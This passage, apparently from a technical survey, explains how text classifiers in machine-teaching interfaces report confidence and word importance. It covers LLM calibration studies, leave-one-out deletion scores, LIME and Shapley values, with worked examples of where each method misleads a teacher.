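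A simpler version of this idea has worked in an interface for non-experts. *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets* (Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues, 2015) describes BrainCel, which fills in missing cells by finding the most similar rows among those the user has taught it. It defines confidence as the average distance to those rows and colours each row from green for close to red for far. A row is red if the user has taught nothing like it or if it is an outlier. Seven people from humanities departments, none with training in statistics or machine learning, each completed two tasks in under 45 minutes. One of them raised a good question about how well the taught rows covered the data by asking why the system was not confident about a correct answer.

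Unlike softmax, BrainCel's measure doesn't show when two labels are about equally likely. A row close to taught examples of both labels appears green, even though either label may be correct. The two measures therefore work best side by side, with distance showing how well the taught examples cover a row and the ranked list showing how closely the labels compete. The BrainCel study was exploratory and too small for statistical comparison. A text classifier would also need a suitable way to measure the distance between texts.

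Whether more information can resolve an uncertainty depends partly on how the designer sets up the task. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two overlapping groups can separate completely when the classifier receives one more fact about each example. The question about the exam may no longer be ambiguous if the classifier also sees the student's previous message. But extra information makes the task harder to learn, so it replaces some of the ambiguity with a need for more training data.

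### Confidence from language models

A large language model used as a classifier writes the label as text, which is normally all that users see. It applies softmax to tokens, the words and parts of words that make up its answer. Software can therefore get a confidence score by reading the probability of the label's token, if the provider allows it, or by prompting the model to give its confidence as a number. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), these two measures are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on the other.

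*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares several methods of estimating confidence on four classification tasks, mainly with the open model Qwen3-32B. When prompted for its confidence in classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the model gave only eight different values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same tendency. Both models date from 2025 and are far behind the current ones, so a designer should check whether a newer model still does this.

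Such clustering makes it hard for a teacher to review the least certain predictions first, because hundreds of texts may have the same confidence. On the film reviews, setting aside the least confident 23.6% of predictions left the rest 97.9% accurate. To get above 98%, the user had to set aside 39.7%, because no confidence value fell in between.

The comparison also exposed a weakness in the ECE. Averaged over the four tasks, random numbers had a better (lower) ECE, at 22.3%, than token probabilities (28.3%) or stated confidence (23.5%). A better test for the teacher's purpose is how often a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. This was about 48% of the time with random numbers, 62% with token probabilities and 66% with stated confidence. Asking the model for its two most likely labels, with a confidence for each, raised the figure to 69% and lowered the ECE to 20.2%.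 A short ranked list therefore gave somewhat better confidence than a single number, though all of these scores are mediocre.

Merdjanovska and colleagues broke up the clusters by combining the two sources. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to the other digits it could have written. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is certain to be 5, the weighted average is 92. With this method, the user had to set aside only 28.1% of the film reviews to reach 98% accuracy. The method requires token probabilities, which the researchers note many commercial services don't provide. Without them, the software can send the same question several times and count how often the model gives each label, but four repetitions allow only a few possible confidence values.

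Neither stated confidence nor token probability is consistently better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed while changing the prompt used to read the token probability. The average token probability of the same answers was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which source was better calibrated. The models answered questions rather than choosing from fixed labels, but the wording of the prompt is still likely to affect a classifier's token probabilities, so it makes sense to test the exact prompt that the teaching interface will use.

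Two papers offer some evidence on why a language model's stated confidence differs from its token probabilities. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that developers don't explicitly train models to state their confidence, and proposes training that rewards them for stating it accurately. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the internal activity of Google's Gemma model and found signals that helped predict its stated confidence even after accounting for the token probabilities, so stated confidence reflects more than those probabilities.

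Training a model to follow instructions can also affect its calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that this training made models overconfident. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested models on sorting users' requests by purpose, a task much like Jill Watson's, found less consistent results. It compared eight pairs of models with and without instruction training, and the instruction-trained model was worse calibrated in five pairs and better calibrated in three. For one small model, the ECE fell from 22.0% to 8.5% with the training. A model's calibration therefore needs to be checked on labelled examples, even when the kind of model is known.

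### Whether people make good use of confidence

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether confidence helps people decide when to rely on a model. They recruited 72 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each fact was shown with the number of people in ten with that characteristic who earned more than that. Participants earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

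After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. They gave their own answer first, then saw information about the model and chose between its answer and their own. Half the participants saw the model's confidence, worded as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers checked that these numbers closely matched the model's actual accuracy. They also varied whether participants saw the model's answer before choosing, and whether the model lacked marital status, which the participants had. This made eight groups of nine people.

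Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high. Participants who didn't see it relied on the model about equally often at every confidence level. The difference between the groups was clear above 80%, and below 60% those who saw the confidence seemed to rely on the model slightly less than the others. The pattern held even when people had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer. Knowing that the model lacked a fact made no significant difference.

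But the joint decisions were no more accurate. Participants scored 65% on their own and the model scored 75%, below its usual 84% because the researchers deliberately included many uncertain cases. People also found the model's low-confidence cases hard, so overruling it didn't help. They mostly agreed already with its high-confidence predictions, so there was little to gain from relying on it more.

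In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed nine new participants a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the model's answer. The bars were Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the facts behind it. They compared these participants with the matching groups from the first experiment. Participants who saw the bars relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence, much like those given no information, and their accuracy did not improve. Participants could in principle work out the model's confidence by adding up the bars on each side, but few people without training would think of it. Marital status often had the longest bar, which looked sensible whether the model was certain or not.

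Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the bars. The task used tables instead of text, and the participants were making decisions, not teaching the model. A teacher who knows the subject should be better placed than these participants, because questions that are hard for a new classifier may be easy for the teacher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence could improve joint accuracy when people and the model make different mistakes, but their experiment didn't test this. The result also depended on a well-calibrated model. If the classifier were overconfident, people who followed its confidence scores would rely on it when they shouldn't.

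Teachers can also treat high confidence as a target. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) watched 14 children aged 7 to 13 train image classifiers with Google's Teachable Machine, which learns from webcam pictures and shows a live confidence bar for each of three labels. The children read a steady 100% on the right label as success and 100% on the wrong label as a mistake. When the bars jumped between labels, the children said the classifier was confused. They also moved closer to the camera or put on glasses to see how the bars changed. One girl, whose head had been in her training pictures, said, "It reaches 60 the more I put my head up".

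Three of the children kept training until the bar reached 100%, which showed only that the classifier recognised pictures like the ones it had just learned from, often with the same face or background. When the children swapped classifiers, many stopped working because a different face was in the picture. One boy solved the problem by covering the camera with a coloured sticker, which made the classifier reliable, but it then recognised colours instead of origami. Dwivedi and colleagues recommend showing confidence to children and having them test one another's classifiers. The study was small, involved images and had adults prompting the children. But adults who teach a text classifier can make the same mistake if they test it only on questions phrased their own way, so questions written by someone else are a better test.

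## Word importance from deleting one word at a time

The simplest way to score the words in a text is to delete each one in turn and see how much the classifier's output changes. Researchers call this leave-one-out, erasure or occlusion. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) credits Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko with introducing it in 2008 as a way to explain single predictions. Taneja and colleagues used it in the Jill Watson teaching system as a simpler, faster version of a method that removes words at random from many copies of a text.

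### The procedure and its cost

The software classifies the whole text and records the probability of every label. It then deletes the first word, classifies what remains, and measures how much the probabilities changed. It puts the word back and does the same for each of the other words in turn.

Scoring the words in a text of n words takes n + 1 queries, one for the full text and one with each word deleted. "How do I turn in an assignment?" has seven words, so it takes eight queries. The software can send them together because none depends on the result of another. The procedure has no random steps, so the scores are the same on every run if the classifier always gives the same output for the same text.

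Eight queries to a small classifier take almost no time, but a 500-word article needs 501, one for the full text and one for each deleted word. The teacher may have to wait if the classifier is a large language model. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) say the full calculation is likely to be intractable for long prompts. They found a way to estimate all the scores with a number of model runs that depends on how much error the user will accept, not on the prompt's length. But each run has to partially weaken words inside the model and trace the effects back through it, which software can't do if it can only send texts and read probabilities. The guarantee on the error also depends on an assumption about how smoothly the output responds to such changes, which they checked on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

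### Measuring how far the probabilities moved

Jill Watson's teaching system measures the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(new ‖ original) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

Here pₖ is the original probability of label k, qₖ is its probability after the deletion, and the sum runs over all labels. The divergence is zero if no probability changed and positive otherwise.

Swapping p and q gives a different score. This formula measures the divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones, which is the natural reading of Taneja and colleagues' description. It weights each label by its new probability, so the score is especially high when a deletion makes a previously unlikely label likely.

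Suppose a classifier with three labels gives these results for the question about turning in an assignment:

| Deleted word | Submission | Estimated time | Grading | Divergence (nats) | Drop in "submission" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| "turn" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.353 | 0.40 |
| "do" | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.0006 | 0.01 |
| "assignment" | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.201 | −0.25 |

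For "turn", the calculation is

0.30 ln(0.30/0.70) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.20) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.10) = −0.254 + 0.277 + 0.330 = 0.353.

Computed in the other direction, the divergence would be 0.345. The divergence for "turn" is more than 600 times that for "do", although the drop in the probability of "submission" is only 40 times as large. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so in a bar chart the bars for words with a modest effect are almost too short to see.

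### A score without a sign

The divergence shows that a word mattered, but not which label it favoured. In the example, "turn" and "assignment" both have high scores. Deleting "turn" makes "submission" much less likely, while deleting "assignment" makes it more likely. A teacher who sees only the divergence could think both words supported the prediction, when "assignment" counted against it.

The drop in one label's probability does have a sign:

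score = p(label, whole text) − p(label, text without the word)

A word's score is positive if the word supported the label and negative if it counted against the label. *AISA* (2026), which describes a safety assistant for highway construction, uses this formula to show which words in a written narrative supported the classifier's top prediction.

The drop doesn't measure changes in the other labels' probabilities. If deleting a word left "submission" at 0.70 but changed the other two labels to 0.05 and 0.25, the drop would be zero and the divergence 0.16. Whether those changes matter depends on the task. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted words from language models' reasoning and measured the effect on the next word. They used a related unsigned divergence, but counted a word as pivotal only if deleting it changed the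 most likely next word and the word actually written was the most likely one either before or after the deletion. Otherwise, a high score might have come from outputs unrelated to the word they were studying.

A signed score also requires a choice of label. The software can use the classifier's first choice until the teacher labels the text, and the correct label after that. Negative scores for the correct label show which words misled the classifier. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found such words in film reviews by measuring the relative change in the logarithm of the correct label's probability. Deleting "skip" helped their classifier recognise "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" as positive. Deleting "revelatory" helped it recognise a negative review that praised one performance in a "flat" film. These scores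 would show a teacher what kind of example to add next.

Even a signed drop can mislead, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. In the earlier softmax example, raw scores of 4, 3 and 2 gave submission a probability of 0.67. If deleting a word raises the score for estimated time from 3 to 5 and leaves the others alone, submission falls to 0.26. The word seems to have supported submission, but it only lowered the score for estimated time. For this reason, *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, uses raw scores by default. If the classifier returns only probabilities, the software can compare two labels by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between their raw scores.

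### Small words with high scores

A high importance score for a seemingly meaningless word may be correct. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a language model's most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. When they deleted "and" from the preceding text, "complete" fell to 8.5% and "significant" became the most likely, at 12.1%. The two words' probabilities were close before the deletion, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. A classifier can be just as sensitive when its top two labels are nearly tied, and a teacher who dismisses the high score as a display fault would miss that.

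Asking a language model which words affected its prediction is less reliable than deleting them. Jiang and colleagues took words whose deletion had changed a model's prediction and asked the same model whether deleting them would change it. Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31% to 80% of these words, depending on the model and the set of questions, and Gemma models for 11% to 46%. People who reviewed 150 of the words for which one Qwen model had wrongly answered no agreed that 87% were unnecessary to the reasoning. The model's answers were therefore a better guide to which words should matter than to which words changed its predictions.

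### Two ways to get the wrong answer

Deleting one word at a time can fail badly when words act together. For example, a toy classifier might use only two words. In one version, the probability of "submission" is 0.9 if the text contains at least one of the words. In the other, it is 0.9 only if the text contains both. Otherwise, the probability is 0.1 in either version.

| | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
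|---|---|---|
| Probability with both words | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with one word | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with neither word | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score of each word | 0 | 0.8 |
| Drop from deleting both words | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose a question contains "submit" and "upload", and either word is enough for the classifier to make its prediction. Deleting one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both words score 0. The divergence would be 0 as well. A teacher would conclude that the classifier doesn't use either word, and might add unnecessary examples to correct this. The mistake is worse if the classifier shouldn't be using the words at all. If it assigns every question that contains "assignment" or "homework" to submission, both words will score 0 in a question that contains both, and the teacher won't see the fault.

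The toy classifier's prediction depends entirely on two words that score near zero, but *AISA* treats such scores as a sign that the prediction did not depend on those words. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) makes the same point with a logic puzzle. Someone asked for the result of "1 OR 1" will answer 1, and will still answer 1 if either value is hidden, so hiding one value at a time would suggest that neither affected the answer.

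The problem also occurs in practice. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) describes image classifiers that remained almost as confident that a picture showed a zebra when parts of the evidence were removed, because many visual features supported the same label. Long texts probably have the same problem, since writers often give several clues to their subject.

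Even a classifier that only adds up word weights can produce misleadingly low importance scores. Suppose two labels have equal raw scores before "submit" and "upload" are counted, and each word adds 5 to the score for submission. The probability of submission is 0.5 with neither word, 0.993 with one and 0.99995 with both. Deleting one word from a text that contains both lowers the probability by only 0.007, although deleting both lowers it by 0.5. Measuring the change in the raw score instead avoids this problem, because deleting either word lowers it by exactly 5. It doesn't help if the classifier has learned that one word is enough.

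**Both words are needed.** Now suppose the words are "turn" and "in". Deleting either one lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so each scores 0.8. The scores add up to 1.6, twice the total change. A teacher would conclude that "turn" is strong evidence for submission by itself, and might expect the classifier to get "Whose turn is it to present?" wrong. The teacher could then spend time adding examples to correct a mistake the classifier doesn't make.

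Both failures have the same cause. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that single deletion scores each word as its own effect plus the full value of every joint effect it takes part in. When both words are needed, neither has an effect of its own and their joint effect is 0.8, so each word scores 0.8. When either word is enough, each has an effect of 0.8 by itself. Having both words adds nothing to having one, so their joint effect must be −0.8, and each word scores 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

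Splitting the total change evenly would give each word 0.4 in both versions. These scores add up correctly, but the teacher couldn't tell from them whether one word was enough or both were necessary. In the second version, no single list of word scores can be added up to predict every deletion, because deleting either word causes a drop of 0.8 and so does deleting both. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) studies this problem for larger numbers of features and conjectures that, when features act only jointly, the total error of even the best list of scores grows exponentially with the number of features.

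### Negation, phrases and repeated words

Negation is a common case of words acting together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the judgement from positive to negative, so "never" gets a high positive score. Methods that score words separately give "fails" a positive score too. A teacher might think the classifier had learned that "fails" is praise, and try to correct it with examples of films that fail. The classifier may already classify those examples correctly, because it treated the pair "never fails" as positive, rather than "fails" alone.

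Phrases cause the same confusion. "Turn in" means submit, but neither word means that alone. If the classifier has learned the phrase, each word's score includes the effect of the whole phrase, and the bars look as they would if each word were important separately. Separate scores also make it hard to see where a phrase begins and ends.

When a word is repeated, the software can delete one occurrence at a time or all of them together. *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics* (2024), a study of classifiers that identify a writer's dialect, notes that deleting a word by its position removes only one occurrence. In "Can I submit late, or must I submit by Friday?", one "submit" remains after each deletion, so both occurrences will score 0 if the classifier only checks whether a word is present.

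Deleting every occurrence of a word at once gives the word a single score and avoids this problem. It works badly when the occurrences have different meanings, as in "When is it my turn, and where do I turn in the slides?" The display could show both scores, which would take one extra query for each repeated word. Neither approach helps with synonyms, since deleting "upload" can have little effect if "submit" is still in the text.

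### Deleting groups of words

Deleting words together measures their joint effect directly. In both versions of the toy classifier, the pair scores 0.8, the true total. Choosing which words to delete together is difficult because there are so many possible groups. Seven words form 21 pairs, and 100 words form 4,950. Testing every combination takes 128 queries for a seven-word question and over a million for a 20-word text.

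The size of the groups also affects the result. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes. Only the larger squares produced an explanation that focused on the main subject. In a text, deleting whole sentences takes few queries and can reveal evidence spread over several words, but it doesn't show which words in the sentence mattered.

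An alternative is to find the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the label. This distinguishes the two versions of the toy classifier, because deleting one word changes the label when both words are required, but both must be deleted when either word is sufficient. Li and colleagues trained a second model to find such sets in hotel reviews, since checking every combination would have taken too long. This model often picked out phrases about the aspect being rated, such as the rooms or the service, but it relied on the classifier's internal workings.

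Kang and colleagues' method needs only queries to the classifier. It masks chosen combinations of words to find the few groups with large joint effects, and it handles texts of up to about 1,000 words or other units. It predicted the effect of new deletions up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. But their settings require roughly 19,000 queries for a 32-word text and 38,000 for a 1,000-word text, so the method is better suited to examining one puzzling mistake than to a display that updates after every example.

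A person who knows the subject can often suggest the groups. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) starts with words, sentences or paragraphs and lets the user select any phrase and make it a separate group. It then removes different combinations of groups, sends each altered text to a language model ten times, and estimates how much each group contributed to the answer. This is more thorough than deleting each group once, but it takes more calls to the model.

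In one example, GPT-4o-mini correctly declined to recommend a restaurant that served only steak tartare to a customer who didn't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences showed that the two relevant sentences mattered most, but not whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. When the user separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", these received high scores. A measure of how well the scores predicted the effect of removing and restoring text rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

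Boyle and colleagues tested the tool with six people with machine learning experience and four without. On a scale from 1 to 7, the novices rated its ease of use at 3.0 and the experienced users at 5.0. The novices had trouble with the underlying concepts, but they rated the tool 6.3 for helping them understand the model, compared with 5.8 from the experienced users. Four other experts then compared the participants' explanations with those from two automatic methods, and preferred the participants' 64% of the time. The study was small, and the preference is evidence only that the explanations were plausible, not that they were faithful to the model. Someone who chooses groups to match the reasoning they expect may also produce scores that seem to confirm it. The tool's fidelity measure is meant to guard against this, but Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that it is partly circular because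 both the scores and the measure depend on removing text.

A simpler version may be enough for a teaching interface. The teacher could select "turn in", or "submit" together with "upload", and the software could delete the selected words and show the new probabilities. This takes one query, and the teacher doesn't need to know how the scores work. It would reveal either failure in the toy classifier if the teacher selected the right words. When a prediction is confident but every word scores near zero, it is better to try deleting groups of words than to conclude that none of them mattered.

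## Word importance from many altered copies of a text

Deleting one word at a time misses the importance of words that can substitute for each other, and testing every combination of deletions takes too many queries unless the text is very short. A compromise is to delete random sets of words from many copies of the text and estimate each word's importance from all the results together. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods that do this.

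### LIME, step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, that imitates the classifier on texts close to the one being explained, and uses the surrogate's weights as the word importances. Because the surrogate learns from the classifier's outputs rather than from correct labels, it also imitates the classifier's mistakes.

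Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does. For the question "How do I turn in an assignment?" and the label "submission", the steps are:

1. Pick a random number from 1 to 7, since the question has seven different words, and delete that many words at random. If a word occurs more than once, delete every occurrence.
2. Send what remains to the classifier and record the probability of "submission".
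3. Give the copy a weight that is larger the fewer words are missing.
4. Repeat until there are 5,000 copies.
5. Fit the surrogate to the recorded probabilities, so that close copies count most.
6. Show the words with the largest weights, usually in one colour if they support the label and another if they count against it.

The surrogate only adds up word weights:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

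Here d is the number of different words, and zᵢ is 1 if word i is still in the copy and 0 if it is missing. The starting value w₀ is the surrogate's prediction for a text with no words left. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy, π(z) is the copy's closeness weight, and the sum runs over all copies. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite otherwise, which keeps the list short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly used K = 10. They found the K words with lasso, a form of regression that pushes the less useful weights to zero, and then fitted the weights of those words again. A classifier with several labels needs a separate surrogate for each label.

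The closeness weight depends only on how many of the d words are missing. If s words are missing,

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²)

The bandwidth, or kernel width, ν controls how quickly the weight falls, and its default is 0.25. For the seven-word question, a copy has a weight of 0.96 with one word missing, 0.62 with three missing, and 0.05 with six missing.

Explaining one text takes 5,000 queries to the classifier. In 2016, that took under three seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, but explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. A teacher could wait three seconds after each example, but sending 5,000 requests to a commercial language model for every question would be slow and expensive.

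For short texts, the software can query every possible version once instead of using random copies, and give each version the weight it would have had on average. This takes fewer queries and removes the randomness. The seven-word question has only 128 versions, so most of the 5,000 copies are repeats, and even a text with 12 different words has only 4,096.

### Different rules, similar scores

The toy classifier's two rules, that either word is enough or that both are needed, show what LIME gains over single deletion and what it still misses. If the surrogate gives equal weight to all four versions of the text, its predictions are:

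| Words left | Either is enough: classifier | Surrogate | Both are needed: classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| one | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Each word's weight is the average probability for copies with the word minus the average for copies without it. This is 0.9 − 0.5 when either word is enough and 0.5 − 0.1 when both are needed, so each word scores 0.4 in both cases. The method avoids the zeros that single deletion gave when either word was enough, but like any method that splits the credit evenly between the words, it produces the same bars for both rules.

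The surrogate is also wrong by 0.2 on every version, and when either word is enough, it predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the original text. An interface could show the surrogate's prediction next to the classifier's. In the toy case, too high a prediction is a sign that the words overlap, and too low a prediction is a sign that they depend on each other.

The closeness weights change these scores. For the two words in a seven-word question, with LIME's default bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give each word about 0.53 if both are needed and 0.27 if either is enough. The teacher still can't infer the rule from the score, because a classifier that adds 0.27 for each word separately would produce the same bars. With a very narrow bandwidth, only the copies with one word missing would count, and LIME would be equivalent to single deletion.

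### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes its use for predictions, where the words are the participants and the change in the classifier's output is divided among them.

The calculation starts with no words and adds them back one at a time, recording how much each word changes the probability when it arrives. A word's effect depends on which words are already there, so the Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders:

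φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of words, S is a set of words that doesn't include word i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the classifier's probability when only the words in S are present. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the n words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

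The toy classifier's two words can be added in only two orders. If either word is enough, whichever comes first adds 0.8 and the second adds nothing. If both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second adds 0.8. Each word comes first in one of the orders, so each averages 0.4 under both rules, the same as LIME gives with equal weights.

Unlike LIME's scores, Shapley values add up correctly. The probability with no words is 0.1, and adding the two scores of 0.4 gives the actual probability of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this local accuracy. They also require missingness, which means that an absent word scores zero, and consistency, which means that if the classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. Building on earlier results in game theory, they proved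 that Shapley values are the only scores that can be added up in this way and have all three properties.

These properties make the division fair, but a teacher usually wants to know what would happen if a word were different, and a fair division may not show that. Suppose a review classifier gives "This is not bad" a 0.5 probability of being favourable. The probability is also 0.5 if both "not" and "bad" are missing, but only 0.1 if just one of them is. Each word lowers the probability by 0.4 if it is added first and raises it by 0.4 if it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of zero. A teacher would conclude that neither word mattered, although deleting either one would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.1.

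### How SHAP estimates it

SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Calculating them exactly requires the classifier's output for every combination of words, which is practical only for short texts. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) describes how Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any classifier, samples some of the combinations instead.

Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of surrogate as LIME, but with different weights. A copy with k of its n words left has the weight

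(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For the seven-word question, the weight is 0.143 when one or six words are left, 0.029 for two or five, and 0.014 for three or four. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and to the empty one, which means that the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression produces the Shapley values.

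LIME gives almost no weight to a copy with only one word left, while Kernel SHAP gives it as much weight as a copy with one word missing. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), this difference in weighting significantly affects how the two methods divide joint effects among the features (here, words). A teacher who switches between LIME and Kernel SHAP may therefore see different words at the top, even though the classifier is the same.

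Kernel SHAP also needs a rule for handling missing words. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the average output over all the texts that could contain the remaining words. That average is hard to compute, so the usual shortcut treats words as independent of one another, even though "turn", for example, makes "in" more likely. Software for text often deletes or masks the missing words instead, as LIME does.

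### What LIME's weights mean for simple classifiers

People can calculate what LIME's weights should be for a classifier they can already read. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that with enough altered copies of the text, the weights settle around fixed values, and they found a formula for those values. If the classifier only checks whether one particular word is present, that word gets a weight of 1 and every other word gets 0.

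They also examined a classifier that accepts a review if it contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave large weights to these three words and weights close to zero to the rest. "Food", which is enough by itself for a review to be accepted, got the largest weight.

Another result covers linear classifiers that use TF-IDF, a common way to turn a text into numbers. TF-IDF multiplies how often a word occurs in the text by a measure of how rare it is in the whole collection, then rescales the numbers so that long texts don't have larger values. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that

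LIME weight ≈ 1.36 × classifier's weight for the word × the word's TF-IDF value

If the classifier's weight for "submit" is 2 and the word's TF-IDF value in this text is 0.3, LIME will show about 0.82. This is higher than their product, 0.6, because deleting other words changes the rescaling and makes the remaining words count for more. The same word will correctly score higher in a text that uses it repeatedly, because it affects the prediction more there. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, but the formula also matched the results of 100 runs with the default bandwidth on a text with 29 different words.

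LIME's weights for the sum of two classifiers are the sum of its weights for each. This helps with classifiers that average many small models, because LIME's weights for the whole classifier are the average of its weights for the small models.

These results don't extend to a large neural network. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out LIME's weights for a small network with one layer of attention, the mechanism by which models such as BERT relate words to one another. They compared LIME with several methods that use the model's internals. On one text, all of the methods marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only two, both based on attention weights, ranked "popular" as the most important word. The researchers concluded that methods like LIME capture more useful information than attention weights do, although their network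 was far simpler than those in use.

### Changes between runs and settings

LIME makes new random copies of the text on each run, so its scores can vary between runs. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of two messages from online discussion groups and recorded the top three words each time. The classifier was 92% accurate at telling messages about electronics from messages about cryptography. For one message, the top three words were always "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For the other, the top words were mostly uninformative.

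Zhang and colleagues regarded those uninformative words as a reason to doubt the model's credibility, though the classifier may in fact have used them. A word that appears in every run deserves the teacher's attention even if it looks meaningless, while a word that appears in only a few may be there by chance. A teacher who sees only one run can't tell which is the case. *S-LIME* (2021) found the same problem outside text, in 100 runs on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 copies per run. Each run reported five features, but only three were selected consistently.

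More copies help, but it is hard to know how many are enough. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) compared explanations made with 1,000 to 7,000 copies to those made with the default 5,000. It used three neural networks, including DistilBERT, the model in the Jill Watson experiment. Average similarity was 82% to 84% on two sets of texts but 71.5% on film reviews, and it was generally lower for longer texts. With fewer than 4,000 copies of a film review, even slight changes in the number of copies produced quite different lists of important words.

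Burger and colleagues also looked for harmless edits that would change an explanation. In a patient's description of symptoms, they changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The classifier's diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", dropped from third to eleventh in the list of important words. Because they searched for edits with this effect, most rewordings will change the list less. Still, a teacher who compares two similar questions shouldn't assume that every difference between their highlighted words reflects something the classifier has learned.

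*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests using the same random numbers every time or choosing the copies by a fixed rule. The teacher would then see the same scores each time the same text came up, but the scores would be no more accurate, and the teacher could no longer tell from their variation that they were uncertain. *S-LIME* instead keeps adding copies until a statistical test indicates that the selection of words is stable. A designer could also run LIME several times and grey out the words whose scores vary most.

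The bandwidth affects word importances even when there are many copies. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counted against the label with a bandwidth of 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and thought the default unsatisfactory in many respects. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the choice of bandwidth among LIME's limitations, along with variation between runs and a failure to account for how features depend on one another.

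### Changes when the classifier retrains

In a teaching session, the classifier changes after every few examples. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can simultaneously be faithful to the model, stable when the model retrains, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature.

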